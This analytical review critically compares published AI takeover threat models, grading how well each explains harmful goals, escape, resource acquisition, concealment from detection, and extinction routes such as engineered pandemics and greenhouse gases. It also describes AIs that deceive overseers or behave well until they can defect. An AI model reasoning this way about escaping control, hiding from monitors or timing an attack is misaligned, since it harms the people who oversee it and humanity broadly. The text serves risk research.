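Suppose a successful attack is worth 100 to the AI, a failed one is worth nothing, and continued cooperation is worth 60. The AI attacks only if it thinks its chance of success is above 60 per cent. If it then learns that its developers are about to delete it, the value of cooperation might fall to 5. The AI would then be much more dangerous with the same capabilities, because any chance of success above 5 per cent would be enough for it to attack.

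Most of the factors that Sotala lists fit in this formula. Allies or a hiding place would protect the AI from retaliation, so it would lose less if it failed. The ability to rebuild infrastructure makes success more valuable, since an AI that relies on the human economy for electricity would damage its own supply in a general attack. A rival AI makes cooperation less attractive, because the rival might win while this one waits. Irrationality is listed twice, once as making an attack more likely and once as making it less likely. An AI might also threaten limited harm to extract resources, without attempting an all-out attack.

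This explains motive well, but the formula takes P as given, and P depends on the AI's means and the resistance it would meet. In the summary table, Sotala gives the threshold for turning against people as "very low to very high", depending on various factors, which doesn't rule out any value.

### Sources of capability

In an individual takeoff, one AI becomes powerful enough to dominate humanity. Sotala describes three ways this could happen, any of which could contribute to the others:

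- Hardware overhang: computers improve faster than software, so when somebody finds an efficient algorithm for general intelligence, there is already enough cheap hardware to run thousands or millions of copies.
- Speed explosion: AIs design faster hardware, run on it, and so need less time to design the next generation.
- Intelligence explosion: AIs design ever more intelligent successors, as in Barrett and Baum's model.

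Sotala also considers how greater intelligence would help an AI win a conflict. Human experts recognise patterns and mentally simulate what will happen next, and an AI could do both with more memory and attention. Much would remain unpredictable, so it could not plan world conquest completely in advance. Sotala compares the AI to an expert at a game, who can't calculate a win from the first move but adapts to each position better than a novice. The comparison makes the AI's skill easier to understand, but it is less helpful for understanding how the AI would get resources, because the rules of a game give both players their pieces.

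In a collective takeoff, no single AI pulls ahead. AIs that think faster than people gain more by trading and sharing discoveries with one another than with humans, so their economy could outgrow the human one. Sotala cites a scenario in which the AI economy grows from the equivalent of 30,000 people to about 5 billion in a decade. That economy would have to more than triple every year, and Sotala doesn't explain where the chips and electricity would come from.

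Power could also shift gradually, as companies and governments hand over one task after another because machines do it more cheaply or better.

An AI could skip all of this if it had a crucial capability, meaning that it was good enough at something sufficiently dangerous. Sotala lists biological warfare, cyberwarfare, social manipulation and "something else". Most of the evidence concerns harm that people can already do. In 2017 the WannaCry worm infected more than 230,000 computers and disrupted health care, and the Soviet Union once had a large biological weapons programme. Sotala concludes that causing the worst harm would not take superhuman ability, and that it has not happened because of the values of the people in key positions.

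Sotala's examples don't show how an AI could cause ten million deaths. Sotala notes that no recorded cyberattack had directly caused even one. The Soviet programme had the capacity for mass killing, but it relied on a state's laboratories and staff. An AI would need some substitute for these, and Sotala says little about this beyond suggesting that a manipulative AI could find human collaborators. The evidence for manipulation includes a study in which software judged people's personalities from their Facebook "likes" more accurately than their friends did, but judging someone's personality is much easier than getting them to help with a catastrophe.

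How capable would an AI have to be? Sotala replies that this depends on the world's defences, and leaves the question to future investigations.

### Escape, release and control by advice

Sotala covers escape in a single paragraph, which says that a sufficiently intelligent AI might manipulate its guards or find a weakness in the physical security, although careful design might still contain it. Nearly the same paragraph appears in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016), a blog post that preceded the chapter. For the chapter, Sotala expanded the discussion of why people might release an AI on purpose, adding criminal and terrorist motives, but added almost nothing on how an AI might get out by itself.

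The chapter specifies release under competitive pressure more fully than any other option. A company that puts an AI in charge can make decisions faster and more cheaply, so its competitors have to follow or lose business. Armed forces have similar incentives, because enemies can jam the links to remotely piloted drones and air combat is already close to the limits of human reactions. Sotala notes that a malfunctioning AI could ruin an established company, which should make its managers cautious, but start-ups have less to lose. Financial firms were also still trusting algorithms with enormous sums after a software fault cost the trading company Knight Capital $440 million in 2012.

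Others might release an AI because they think it deserves freedom, or because they wrongly believe it is harmless. Someone who is dying or losing a war might accept the danger for a small chance that it would save them.

An AI could also gain control while still confined, if people always did what it advised. Officials who follow a trusted system can avoid blame when things go wrong. Sotala cites cases collected by the writer Cathy O'Neil in which teachers lost their jobs because of a computer model's scores. In some of O'Neil's cases, people doubted a model's results but deferred to it anyway.

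The chapter describes what people might do for an AI in much more detail than what an AI might do against their will. This is understandable, since there was plenty of evidence about companies and officials but none about escaped superintelligences.

### One AI or several

Sotala expects a single AI to matter only if it takes off very quickly or its developer keeps a long lead, and doubts that anyone could keep such a lead for more than a few years. Otherwise there would be several AIs, perhaps from competing developers. Those with human values might help defend people against the rest, but they would have to succeed every time. If none of the AIs shared human values, people would be harmed as the AIs fought each other.

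The chapter counts many copies with the same goals as one AI. This simplifies the catalogue but hides a step, because copies running in different places would still have to share information and agree on a plan. Sotala (2016), in *AI risk model*, treated collaborating AIs as a separate case. The post suggested that such AIs might have a superhuman ability to coordinate even if none was superintelligent alone, but did not explain where this ability would come from.

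### Following one route

Sotala combines the menus into four example scenarios. The "classic takeover" combines a decisive advantage, a high threshold for turning on people, an intelligence explosion, escape, and a single AI. The AI becomes better at designing AI than its programmers and improves itself. This step has a mechanism, since each improvement helps with the next. The AI then escapes to the internet, but the scenario doesn't explain how. It acquires "sufficient influence and resources in secret" and carries out a strike that ends humanity's dominance. The attack formula can explain why the AI waits, but nothing explains how it obtains the resources, why nobody notices, or what kind of strike could succeed.

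The catalogue has no separate menu for resources or secrecy. Leaving aside the threshold, its menus contain 22 options, which combine in 324 ways, though some combinations make little sense. An author could work through all 324 without having to decide how an escaped AI pays for equipment or avoids investigators.

Having people release the AI for economic reasons, instead of having it escape, solves part of the problem. An AI in charge of a corporation has the corporation's money and staff, and doesn't need to hide them. Sotala similarly points out that protecting automated factories from hackers would achieve little if an AI already ran them or could afford to buy access. The "gradual takeover" scenario uses this option, but leaves out the final step. The AIs make all the decisions, people enjoy the benefits "for the while being", and Sotala stops before anything terrible happens.

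### Whether a menu specifies a step

A list of options specifies a step only if the author describes at least one option well enough to assess. If somebody writes that the imaginary bank ran out of cash because depositors left, other banks stopped lending to it, or an employee stole the money, readers have three possibilities to investigate but still don't know how any of them would have happened. Sotala describes release under competitive pressure well enough to assess, but not escape, and the other options listed beside escape don't make it any clearer.

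A list can still be useful for other purposes. *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* defends exhaustive taxonomies as a way to map a future that nobody can know directly. Sotala wants readers to think like security specialists, who look for ways a system could fail, and a label may be enough for that. A developer who reads the word "desperation" might notice a danger that nobody had planned for. But a list that includes "something else" isn't exhaustive, and Chin finds the categories in this literature fairly subjective. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) criticises similar work more harshly, for showing that catastrophes are conceivable without offering guidance for action. Sotala acknowledges at the end of the chapter that each route still needs a separate assessment of its plausibility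 and of the best safeguards against it.

The grades below reflect the best-described option for each step.

| Step | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful goal | Named | Sotala leaves the origin of harmful values to other authors |
| Loss of developer control | Supported | Release under competitive pressure has conditions, evidence and an obstacle |
| Physical resources | Explained | Owners hand them over |
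| Detection and response | Named | The AI acts "in secret" or has protection from retaliation |
| Coordination between AI systems | Named | AIs trade with one another, but there is no account of joint action against people |
| Catastrophic act or seizure of power | Named | Sotala lists kinds of attack without explaining how one would kill ten million people |
| Irreversibility | Named | Disorder might contribute to a worse failure later |

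This grading is generous, because loss of developer control and physical resources would both drop to "named" if only the case of an AI that escapes were graded. The low grade for harmful goals is not a criticism, since Sotala explicitly leaves that subject out.

Coordination is the hardest step to classify as abstract or concrete. Sotala is among the few authors who discuss several AI systems at any length, and explains why they would prefer to trade with each other, but trading partners don't necessarily fight wars together. In "the wars of the desperate AIs", the example scenario with several hostile systems, each one attacks despite poor odds because it expects a more capable AI to make its odds even worse.

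## Carlsmith's six premises and the philosophical papers that followed

Sotala lists many routes to catastrophe and gives no overall probability. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, makes a single argument with six premises and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. The argument concerns systems that make plans, understand how power would help those plans, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness.

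| Premise (all by 2070) | Probability | Length of main discussion |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | About 3 pages |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | About 4 pages |
| 3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but still look attractive to use | 40% | About 16 pages |
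| 4. Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | About 8 pages |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | About 7 pages |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | About 1 page |

Carlsmith's probabilities for the six premises multiply to 5.1 per cent, which he rounds to 5. He would add a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't quite fit the premises. In May 2022 he added a note raising his total to more than 10 per cent, without saying which premises' probabilities had changed. The chapter in *Essays on Longtermism* keeps all six premises. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) restates them, then disputes the reasoning behind premises 3 and 4.

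Premise 5 is where an AI would have to obtain resources, get past society's defences and win. Carlsmith gives it seven pages, compared with about 31 for premises 1 to 4 together. Premises 1 and 2 have less space than premise 5, and he openly leaves the forecasting behind premise 1 to other work, so the page count doesn't show that he neglected premise 5. But most of its seven pages are about whether people would respond well to early trouble, and only about two describe how an AI might gain power.

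### How much depends on premise 5

If the other five probabilities stay as they are, the total is 0.128 times the probability of premise 5.

| Probability of premise 5 | Total probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3% |
| 25% | 3.2% |
| 40% (Carlsmith's figure) | 5.1% |
| 75% | 9.6% |

Multiplying the probability of any other premise by 7.5 would have the same effect, provided the result didn't exceed 100 per cent. Premise 5 is a problem because the text gives readers so little help in choosing between 10 and 75 per cent. Carlsmith reports that his central estimate of the total moves between about 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood and on which considerations he has in mind, and that low and high guesses for all the premises give totals of about 1 and 40 per cent. Disagreement about premise 5 alone is enough to cover nearly all of the range from 1 to 10 per cent.

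Carlsmith defends the 40 per cent in a short paragraph. He doesn't assume that a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, would lead to the disempowerment of everybody, which is a far more extreme outcome. But he argues that a world that had let AI do that much damage would already be in serious trouble and might not regain control. Both points are reasonable, but neither is about how an AI would get from the damage to the disempowerment. A footnote in the same section cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion, and governments were still running the country afterwards.

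Carlsmith answers such comparisons by arguing that an AI would be an opponent. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't actively resist cleanup. This is a good reason to expect the damage from an AI to be harder to stop than a hurricane's, though how much harder depends on what the AI could do.

In the appendix, Carlsmith gives a shorter argument with three premises to check whether the number of premises in the longer one had biased his total. The total again comes to about 5 per cent. The last premise, which he puts at 20 per cent, is that misaligned systems in use will disempower humans on a catastrophic scale. It combines premises 4, 5 and 6 of the longer argument, so the step from seeking power to getting it no longer has a separate premise.

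### Why correction might fail

Carlsmith uses "correction" to mean noticing that an AI is seeking power and preventing it from succeeding. This could be as easy as shutting down a system that a laboratory catches trying to open a Bitcoin wallet, or as hard as removing one that has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers. He thinks correction might well work, so he needs to give reasons why it might not.

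Earlier writers often used take-off to explain an AI's victory. If one system becomes vastly more capable very quickly, nobody has time to respond. Carlsmith points out that people conflate several ideas about take-off. It can be fast without breaking from past trends, and it can break from them without leaving one actor far ahead. AI can also speed up AI research without any single system improving itself. Carlsmith assumes none of these developments, so his argument applies to many futures that Barrett and Baum's tree leaves out, but he can't use overwhelming superiority to explain an AI's victory. The AI in his argument may have to compete with other AI systems, including some that work for its human opponents.

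A slower take-off should produce what Carlsmith calls warning shots, in which people catch fairly weak systems lying, breaking out of test environments or taking resources without permission. He doubts that these would be enough. People may recognise a problem but fail to solve it, or settle for a superficial fix. For example, developers might penalise a system for lying, and it might learn to avoid only the lies they can detect. More capable systems can better predict what their developers will notice, so incidents might become rarer while the dangerous goals remain. Some developers might also carry on despite knowing the danger, because they want the profits or think the risk is small, and this would put pressure on more careful competitors to do the same.

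His main evidence for that last possibility is climate change. The first calculations of the greenhouse effect date from 1896, the issue reached senior levels of government in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s, yet the problem was still growing when he wrote. Carlsmith concedes that harm from AI could be more immediate and easier to trace to its source, which should make a response more likely.

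The climate comparison helps explain why governments might let dangerous systems come into use. It is weaker evidence about what would happen once an AI had started taking money or computers, because banks, network operators and the police would then have to act within days. Their record on fraud and cybercrime would be more informative, but Carlsmith doesn't examine it.

### Eleven mechanisms

Carlsmith then lists eleven factors that could affect whether an AI's attempt to gain power succeeds. He calls them illustrations and warns that any real case would probably involve things nobody can anticipate.

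| Mechanism | What it explains | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Capability enhancement | Why an AI would want to improve, and why beating the best individuals doesn't mean beating the best organisations | Whether it could get the computing power, data and trial runs that improvement needs |
| Secrecy | Why power-seeking is easier when nobody knows about it | How long an AI could hide, and from whom |
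| Hacking | Why access to other computers would help with several of the other items | How its skill would compare with the defences of the time |
| Compute | Why more computing power would help, by running more or faster copies | How it would get enough when demand is high and chip factories cost billions |
| Financial resources | Why money helps, and what broad kinds of income there are | How much an AI could get from its starting position |
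| Automated infrastructure | Why equipment that needs no workers would be easier for an AI to control | How much of it would exist, and how control would pass to the AI |
| Human labour | Why people might work for an AI, willingly or under threat | How many would, and whether they could do what it needs |
| Social influence | Why weakening or steering institutions would reduce opposition | How influence over some people becomes control over most |
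| Technology development | Why better technology brings power | Where the laboratories, workers and time would come from |
| Coordination | Why acting together would be an advantage | How copies or separate systems would agree and keep to the agreement |
| Destructive capacity | Why threats or mass harm could end resistance | How an AI would obtain the means, and what it would depend on afterwards |

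Many of the entries depend on something Carlsmith doesn't measure, such as the strength of future cybersecurity or the extent of automation. He included the list partly to show that getting power is harder than seeking it, and it does that well. It would also be a good starting point for investigating premise 5. But a reader who accepts every entry still doesn't know whether an AI could disempower humanity, because those conditions could all turn out badly for the AI.

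The mechanisms can also conflict. Research and manufacturing can require large facilities that people would notice, as Carlsmith observes, so an AI would struggle to build much while staying hidden. In a footnote he suggests that misaligned systems might eventually operate in the open, with some human support. That would remove the conflict, but an author would then have to explain who the supporters are and why their opponents don't stop them. Specifying premise 5 would require saying which of these advantages an AI has at the start, how one could lead to the next, and where somebody could interrupt the process.

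Carlsmith is more convincing about how AI could gain resources when he describes people handing them over. In his discussion of premise 4, he imagines chimpanzees clever enough to design vaccines and win elections, who will work for humans if the incentives are right but would take power given the chance. During a pandemic, people would face strong pressure to use them. Those who refused their help would lose elections and fall behind business rivals, so the chimpanzees would gradually gain influence through ordinary use. AI could gain influence in a similar way, without theft or escape. Carlsmith notes that an AI's main route to power could be largely peaceful, such as selling valuable goods and services. He does not explain how an AI with many customers would come to rule them.

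### Feedback and permanence

Carlsmith himself provides the strongest material against premise 5. He expects that serious incidents would lead to product recalls, new laws and perhaps international agreements, and that a frightening enough failure could bring bans that seem politically impossible today. There are precedents for such restraint. Accidents contributed to a retreat from nuclear power in countries such as the United States, fewer countries have nuclear weapons than he would have predicted in 1950, and people have largely refrained from human cloning for ethical reasons.

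These corrective loops could fail if capabilities advance faster than people can learn from incidents, or if safe systems cost more or perform worse than dangerous ones, which would put anyone defending with safe systems at a disadvantage. A misaligned system might also behave well for years after its release because it expects to be caught if it misbehaves, then change its behaviour when other systems have caused enough disruption to improve its chances. Carlsmith finds these futures "difficult to analyze in any detail" because they involve so many actors and feedback loops. That explains the missing detail about the course of a whole crisis better than it explains the missing detail about single questions within it, such as how an AI would pay for a chip factory.

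Premise 5 also requires the disempowerment to be permanent. Carlsmith considers whether humans might share power with misaligned systems because they couldn't remove them. There might be so many backup copies that destroying them all would mean shutting down the internet, or the AI might control weapons that made further conflict too destructive. He suspects this arrangement would be unstable, because systems with long-term goals would have reason to keep adding to their power. He doesn't pursue the subject in depth, but his examples give some idea of why people might be unable to reverse their losses.

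### Three reasons in a survey

The later journal articles mostly give less detail than Carlsmith's report about how an AI would gain power, even though the report didn't go through a journal's review.

Bales and colleagues divide the Problem of Power-Seeking into four questions, one of which is why an AI that sought power would get it. They answer in three short paragraphs. A system might be "supercapable", meaning far better than humans at tasks useful for gaining power, such as developing military technology or trading shares. Cheap copying might make AI systems so numerous that they would hold great collective power if they cooperated. People might also give up power voluntarily, as when an army lets AI control its drones.

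These headings are reasonable, but the survey doesn't develop them. It covers goals much more thoroughly. In one example, developers rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to steer in circles collecting points without finishing the race. In another, a system trained to collect apples and avoid monsters kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone. Bales and colleagues also discuss two objections to the argument, that capable systems might develop motives like ours and that humans can design and regulate AI safely. Neither is an objection to the idea that a power-seeking system would succeed, and they don't list that idea among the questions they call unsettled in their conclusion.

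The survey does contain a criticism that could be extended to this step. It comes up in connection with the philosopher David Chalmers, who argued that AI could rapidly improve itself if greater intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Bales and colleagues write the relationship as:

C(t) = a × I(t)

C is the capacity to design intelligent systems at time t, I is the amount of intelligence available, and a is a positive constant. They point out that the formula makes sense only if intelligence has something like a numerical scale. If we can only rank systems from less to more intelligent, "twice as intelligent" has no meaning. The same caution applies to premise 5, because knowing that an AI ranks above every human doesn't tell us how much more it could accomplish against organised opposition.

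### Dung's definition of capability

Dung argues for a bolder conclusion than Carlsmith's, that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. The argument has five premises:

1. Humanity is able to build AI capable of permanently disempowering it.
2. If so, somebody will build such AI.
3. If somebody builds it, some of it will be misaligned.
4. If some of it is misaligned, some misaligned AI will try to disempower humanity.
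5. If a capable and misaligned AI tries, it will succeed.

The fifth premise resembles Carlsmith's, but Dung makes it almost true by definition. Dung calls an AI "capable" of disempowering humanity only if it would succeed whenever it tried, so the premise only has to add that success would come before 2100. Dung is open about this, and the argument is logically valid. But the definition leaves the first premise to establish that an AI would succeed if it tried, so readers have to look there for the support.

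Dung illustrates the definition with the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, who is capable of beating Dung because he would win if he tried. We can be confident of this because Carlsen has a long record against strong opponents. AI systems have no comparable record of trying to overpower societies, so the claim that they could do it needs other support.

The main argument is that humans dominate other mammals because of their superior cognitive abilities, so a sufficiently superior AI could probably dominate humans. Carlsmith finds this analogy suggestive but far from conclusive. He points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they never controlled what happened to mice. He adds that a single human without education or tools might do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. Human power depends heavily on accumulated culture and technology, which a new AI would have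 to obtain or get permission to use.

Dung adds that AI systems work quickly, don't tire, can communicate almost instantly and might run as hundreds of thousands of copies. They might also help design better successors, and people are already connecting them to the internet and considering military uses. Dung doesn't connect these advantages in a sequence that ends with humanity losing. Dung discusses two objections to the first premise, that an economic collapse could halt progress and that present methods might never produce sufficiently general AI. Dung sets aside the question of whether such an AI would win because the answer seems clear to Dung. This fits Carlsmith's later remark that the classic arguments assume takeover would be easy by many paths.

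Dung examines the defence more closely than the attack. Some optimists hope that a well-behaved AI could protect people from a misaligned one. Dung replies that this would require alignment to be fairly easy, lessons from weaker systems to carry over to dangerous ones, the first developer to be responsible, and the protective AI to be able to stop the others. He thinks it unlikely that all four conditions would hold. This is a useful way to test an optimistic story, and it could also be applied to an AI takeover, which would have its own conditions, such as access to equipment and freedom from interference. Dung doesn't set these out.

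### What people would lose

Bales begins with AI systems that are already powerful, which is where Dung stops. Whether humans would then lose power matters for premise 5, because Carlsmith defines power as whatever helps many kinds of agents to pursue many kinds of objectives. Philosophers call this "power to" do things and distinguish it from "power over" other people. Somebody who cures cancer may become rich and influential while the patients also gain, since they live longer and can do more. An AI could therefore become very powerful in Carlsmith's sense without disempowering anyone.

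Bales separates three kinds of loss. Domination means that AI systems have illegitimate power over people. Incapacitation means that people can no longer build good lives, for example because they lack food or shelter. Disenfranchisement means that humanity loses its influence over the direction of civilisation. One kind of loss can occur without another. If humans kept the Earth while AI systems developed the rest of the Milky Way, people might live well and still have no say in most of what civilisation did.

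An AI might seek power over people to use their labour or to stop them interfering. Bales notes that this reasoning works only within what he calls a Goldilocks zone. A weak AI couldn't control people, while a very strong one might have no use for their labour and nothing to fear from them. Even within that zone, force might not be the AI's best option. Countries often trade for what they want because war is expensive and its outcome uncertain. People under attack could also retaliate with AI systems of their own.

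Another route to disempowerment doesn't depend on the Goldilocks zone. An AI with goals so large and long-lasting that it always wanted more could take the resources people need, even if it had no interest in controlling people. Bales considers it an open empirical question whether future systems will have such goals, but he guesses that AI won't seek power insatiably.

Bales ends with ten claims that bear on how likely radical disempowerment is. The three about how AI would gain power closely match the three reasons in the survey he co-wrote, and he again leaves them for others to establish. He also sets aside most interactions among many AI systems, which he thinks would need their own paper.

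| Step | Carlsmith | Bales and colleagues | Dung | Bales, on AI takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful goal | Supported | Supported | Explained | Explained |
| Loss of developer control | Supported | Explained | Explained | Not needed |
| Physical resources | Explained | Named | Named | Not needed |
| Detection and response | Explained | Named | Explained | Named |
| Coordination between AI systems | Named | Named | Named | Named |
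| Catastrophic act or seizure of power | Named | Named | Named | Explained |
| Irreversibility | Explained | Not needed | Explained | Not needed |

Carlsmith's grade for physical resources depends on his account of people handing them over, as Sotala's did. The eleven mechanisms alone would justify only "named". Dung and the survey also mention voluntary handover, but too briefly to show how AI systems that control particular tasks would come to control enough resources to overpower everyone else. A reader impressed by Carlsmith's discussion of warning shots might raise his grade for detection and response to "supported", though his evidence there is mostly about slow political failures.

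Bales's column contains "not needed" because his conclusion is conditional. His grade for the seizure of power covers only how AI power would lead to a loss for humans. Dung's grade for irreversibility is the least secure in the table. Dung expects disempowerment through extinction, which is certainly permanent, but calls killing everyone an effective and simple way to prevent interference without explaining how an AI would do it.

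## RAND's test of three ways to cause extinction

Dung describes killing everyone as a simple way for an AI to prevent interference. In May 2025, three RAND researchers published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, 2025), which examines how simple it would be. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist, proposed the project and worked on it with an engineer and a mathematician. Most pathway analyses explain an AI's motives at length and say little about the physical harm. The RAND team did the reverse, quantifying the harm and then listing the conditions an AI would have to meet to cause it.

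### A hypothesis that one scenario could refute

As Vermeer explains in Scientific American, the team hypothesized that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity", because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. A single good counterexample would refute this, so the team looked for one.

RAND counted only human extinction, not the collapse of society or a global catastrophe with survivors. A disaster that killed 99 per cent of humanity would cause almost 800 times as many deaths as Sotala's threshold of ten million, but it would not meet RAND's.

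The team left out two topics that other authors cover at length. They asked only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try. They also gave no overall probability, because they doubted that policymakers gain much from forecasts of extinction by 2100, which often fall between 0 and 10 per cent.

The word "conclusively" makes the hypothesis ambiguous. A scenario can be physically possible and still depend on untested assumptions, and the hypothesis doesn't specify how many of these it can include and still count as conclusive. This ambiguity mattered for one of the three threats.

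### Three threats and three verdicts

For nuclear weapons, Vermeer assumes the AI controls all of the more than 12,000 warheads that nine countries possess. Their explosions could not reach everyone, contaminate all the world's usable farmland, or produce as much ash as the impact that killed the dinosaurs. The team found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with these weapons, though Vermeer writes only that a nuclear war would "probably" leave survivors. The ash argument is weaker than the farmland argument, because a smaller disaster than the one that killed the dinosaurs could still starve humans, who depend on crops. Supporting it would require an estimate of how many people could continue to feed themselves.

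The survival arithmetic is clearest for pandemics. If a pathogen killed 99.99 per cent of about 8 billion people, the number left would be:

8,000,000,000 × 0.0001 = 800,000

Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could eventually restore the species, so even this pandemic would leave well over a hundred times as many as necessary. But the number of survivors matters less than where they are. If one person in 10,000 survived everywhere, a town of 50,000 would have five people left, who would have to find others before they could rebuild anything. An isolated community that escaped infection would be much better off. Vermeer treats such communities as the main obstacle to extinction, since people would isolate themselves once they understood the danger.

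In the article, Vermeer calls pandemics a plausible extinction threat. The report is more guarded. In the passages quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the team writes that it could not determine whether the pathogen scenario presents a likely extinction risk, and could not rule it out.

The third threat is malicious geoengineering, meaning deliberately heating the planet. The team thinks carbon dioxide would not be enough, because people could move towards the poles. But much stronger greenhouse gases exist, and the team calculated that enough of them would make all of Earth uninhabitable. The team calls this "a true extinction threat" and a potential falsification of its hypothesis, but also writes that "it is unclear how AI might be instrumental in causing this effect".

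So the scenario that did best on the physical test doesn't explain how an AI would bring it about. Whether it refutes the hypothesis depends on the meaning of "conclusively". It does if the scenario only has to show that the physical effect would kill everyone. If it must also show how an AI would cause that effect, the hypothesis stands, but only because nobody has supplied that explanation.

### Why the early steps stay blank

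Leaving out motive explains some of this pattern. An author who assumes the harmful goal doesn't need any of the thirty-two boxes in the last stage of Barrett and Baum's tree. The remaining questions include ones in physics and epidemiology, some of which researchers can answer by counting warheads or studying past plagues.

That is only part of the explanation. Access affects whether an AI could succeed, because it can't use warheads it can't get hold of. In the nuclear case, the team can assume access without explaining how the AI got it, because they conclude that the AI would fail to cause extinction anyway.

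Extinction is physically possible in the geoengineering scenario, so the conclusion depends on whether an AI could organise the manufacturing and keep it hidden. Without those steps, the scenario poses no extinction threat from AI. Assuming them therefore leaves a serious gap in the analysis, though the same shortcut was harmless in a scenario where extinction was ruled out on physical grounds.

The team examined how AI might lead to nuclear war, even though its verdict on extinction didn't depend on this. According to The Sociable, they considered a government that deliberately gives AI a role in its nuclear decisions, an AI that deceives the people who make those decisions, and an AI that gains unauthorised control while safeguards are weak. The first needs no theft or escape, and it resembles the voluntary handovers of power that Sotala and Carlsmith describe.

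### Four requirements

The team also identified four things an AI would need to cause extinction. Vermeer's article has five paragraphs on the three threats and one on these requirements.

| Requirement | What the team adds | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| An objective to cause extinction | None of the scenarios could happen by accident | Where the objective would come from |
| Control of key physical systems | The AI would need human help or generally capable robots | How it would get either |
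| Persuasion and concealment | In the geoengineering case, the AI would have to hide its intent, its actions and their effects | How long it could do so, and from whom |
| Operating without people | After enough deaths, the infrastructure that AI now relies on would almost certainly shut down | What would replace human maintenance |

Vermeer writes that an AI lacking any one of the four requirements would fail. In a fault tree, this would be an AND gate with four inputs, and the team examines none of them in much detail. Vermeer finds it plausible that somebody could build an AI that meets all four, perhaps without intending to, and mentions that developers have already observed AI with a capacity for scheming. That observation is some evidence about whether an AI could deceive people, but very little about whether it could run a power grid.

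The first requirement seems to contradict Sienicki and Sienicki, who hold that catastrophic AI risk does not require an explicit intention to harm humanity. Much of the disagreement comes from a difference in scope, since RAND's statement covers extinction by three particular methods, while Sienicki and Sienicki include civilisational collapse and permanent disempowerment among their outcomes.

RAND's argument for the requirement still has a weak point. RAND reasons that geoengineering on the necessary scale could not be unintentional, because the AI would have to hide what it was doing from human observers. Hiding something shows that the AI expects people to object, but not that it wants them extinct. The paperclip maximiser, the best-known example in the literature, has no final goal concerning humans. It meets the requirement only if "objective" includes killing people as a means to something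 else, and that reading makes the requirement easier to meet than it sounds.

RAND says an AI would need either people or capable robots to control physical systems. This tells readers what to look for, but it doesn't explain how an AI would come to direct a chemical industry. RAND discusses the robots in a separate paper.

Concealment is similar. Of the three things an AI would have to hide in the geoengineering scenario, the effects look hardest to hide, because anyone with the right instruments can sample the air. To specify this step, an author would have to explain why the people taking those samples noticed nothing, or why their warnings had no result. Later RAND work takes up the response to a rogue AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes response exercises, and *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025)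 assesses emergency measures.

The team's reasoning is best on the fourth requirement. An AI that killed most of humanity would also kill the people who keep its electricity running, and it would then have to pursue the remaining communities without them. This complicates the other requirements in a way the list doesn't show. An AI might rely on persuaded humans at first, but they would be dying along with everyone else, so it would need to replace them before the disaster was far advanced.

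Some scenarios may not require all four capabilities. The Sociable lists three minimum capabilities for geoengineering: large-scale manufacturing, concealment and the objective of causing extinction. It doesn't include surviving without human maintainers. If that list is right, Vermeer's claim that an AI must have all four is wrong for geoengineering, the scenario that came closest to refuting the hypothesis.

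### The grades

The grades below rest on Vermeer's article and on the findings that The Sociable quotes.

| Step | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful goal | Named | The team requires an extinction objective and deliberately doesn't ask how it would arise |
| Loss of developer control | Named | Vermeer mentions deceptive AI, but escaping its developers isn't one of the four requirements |
| Physical resources | Named | People or robots would supply the labour, with no account of how the AI gets them |
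| Detection and response | Named | The AI must avoid detection for long enough |
| Coordination between AI systems | Not needed | The scenarios require only one AI |
| Catastrophic act or seizure of power | Supported | The physical effects come with quantities, comparisons and obstacles |
| Irreversibility | Supported | The team considers how many survivors would be enough and what could stop them recovering |

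No analysis in the earlier tables is graded "supported" on either of the last two steps. The grade for the catastrophic act covers only physical effects. If it instead covered how an AI would cause those effects, the geoengineering scenario would be graded "named" at best.

On irreversibility, the team also warn that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe, so extinction could follow even if enough people survived the first disaster. The minimum of a few thousand therefore looks less safe than it does in the article. Sotala raises a similar worry but does not say how many survivors would be enough.

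### A reply and a request for a counterexample

A month after the RAND report, the Existential Risk Observatory published a reply on LessWrong, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025). The reply praises RAND's team for focusing on what AI could do instead of on alignment, but argues that they reached the wrong conclusion.

One objection is that an advanced AI wouldn't be limited to nuclear weapons, pathogens and the climate. The Observatory accuses the team of trying to predict the plans of something vastly smarter than they are. This is a fair complaint about any general conclusion drawn from three cases, but it has less force against the physical limits within each case, since the number of warheads in the world doesn't depend on how intelligent their controller is.

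A more interesting objection is that an AI could take control first and cause extinction later, by any means and over any length of time. People who seize power seldom kill everybody in the territory they want. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about 0.01 per cent of the population. If an AI took control first, the survival arithmetic would be much less relevant, because people living under a hostile AI might not be free to find one another and rebuild, as RAND's 800,000 survivors are.

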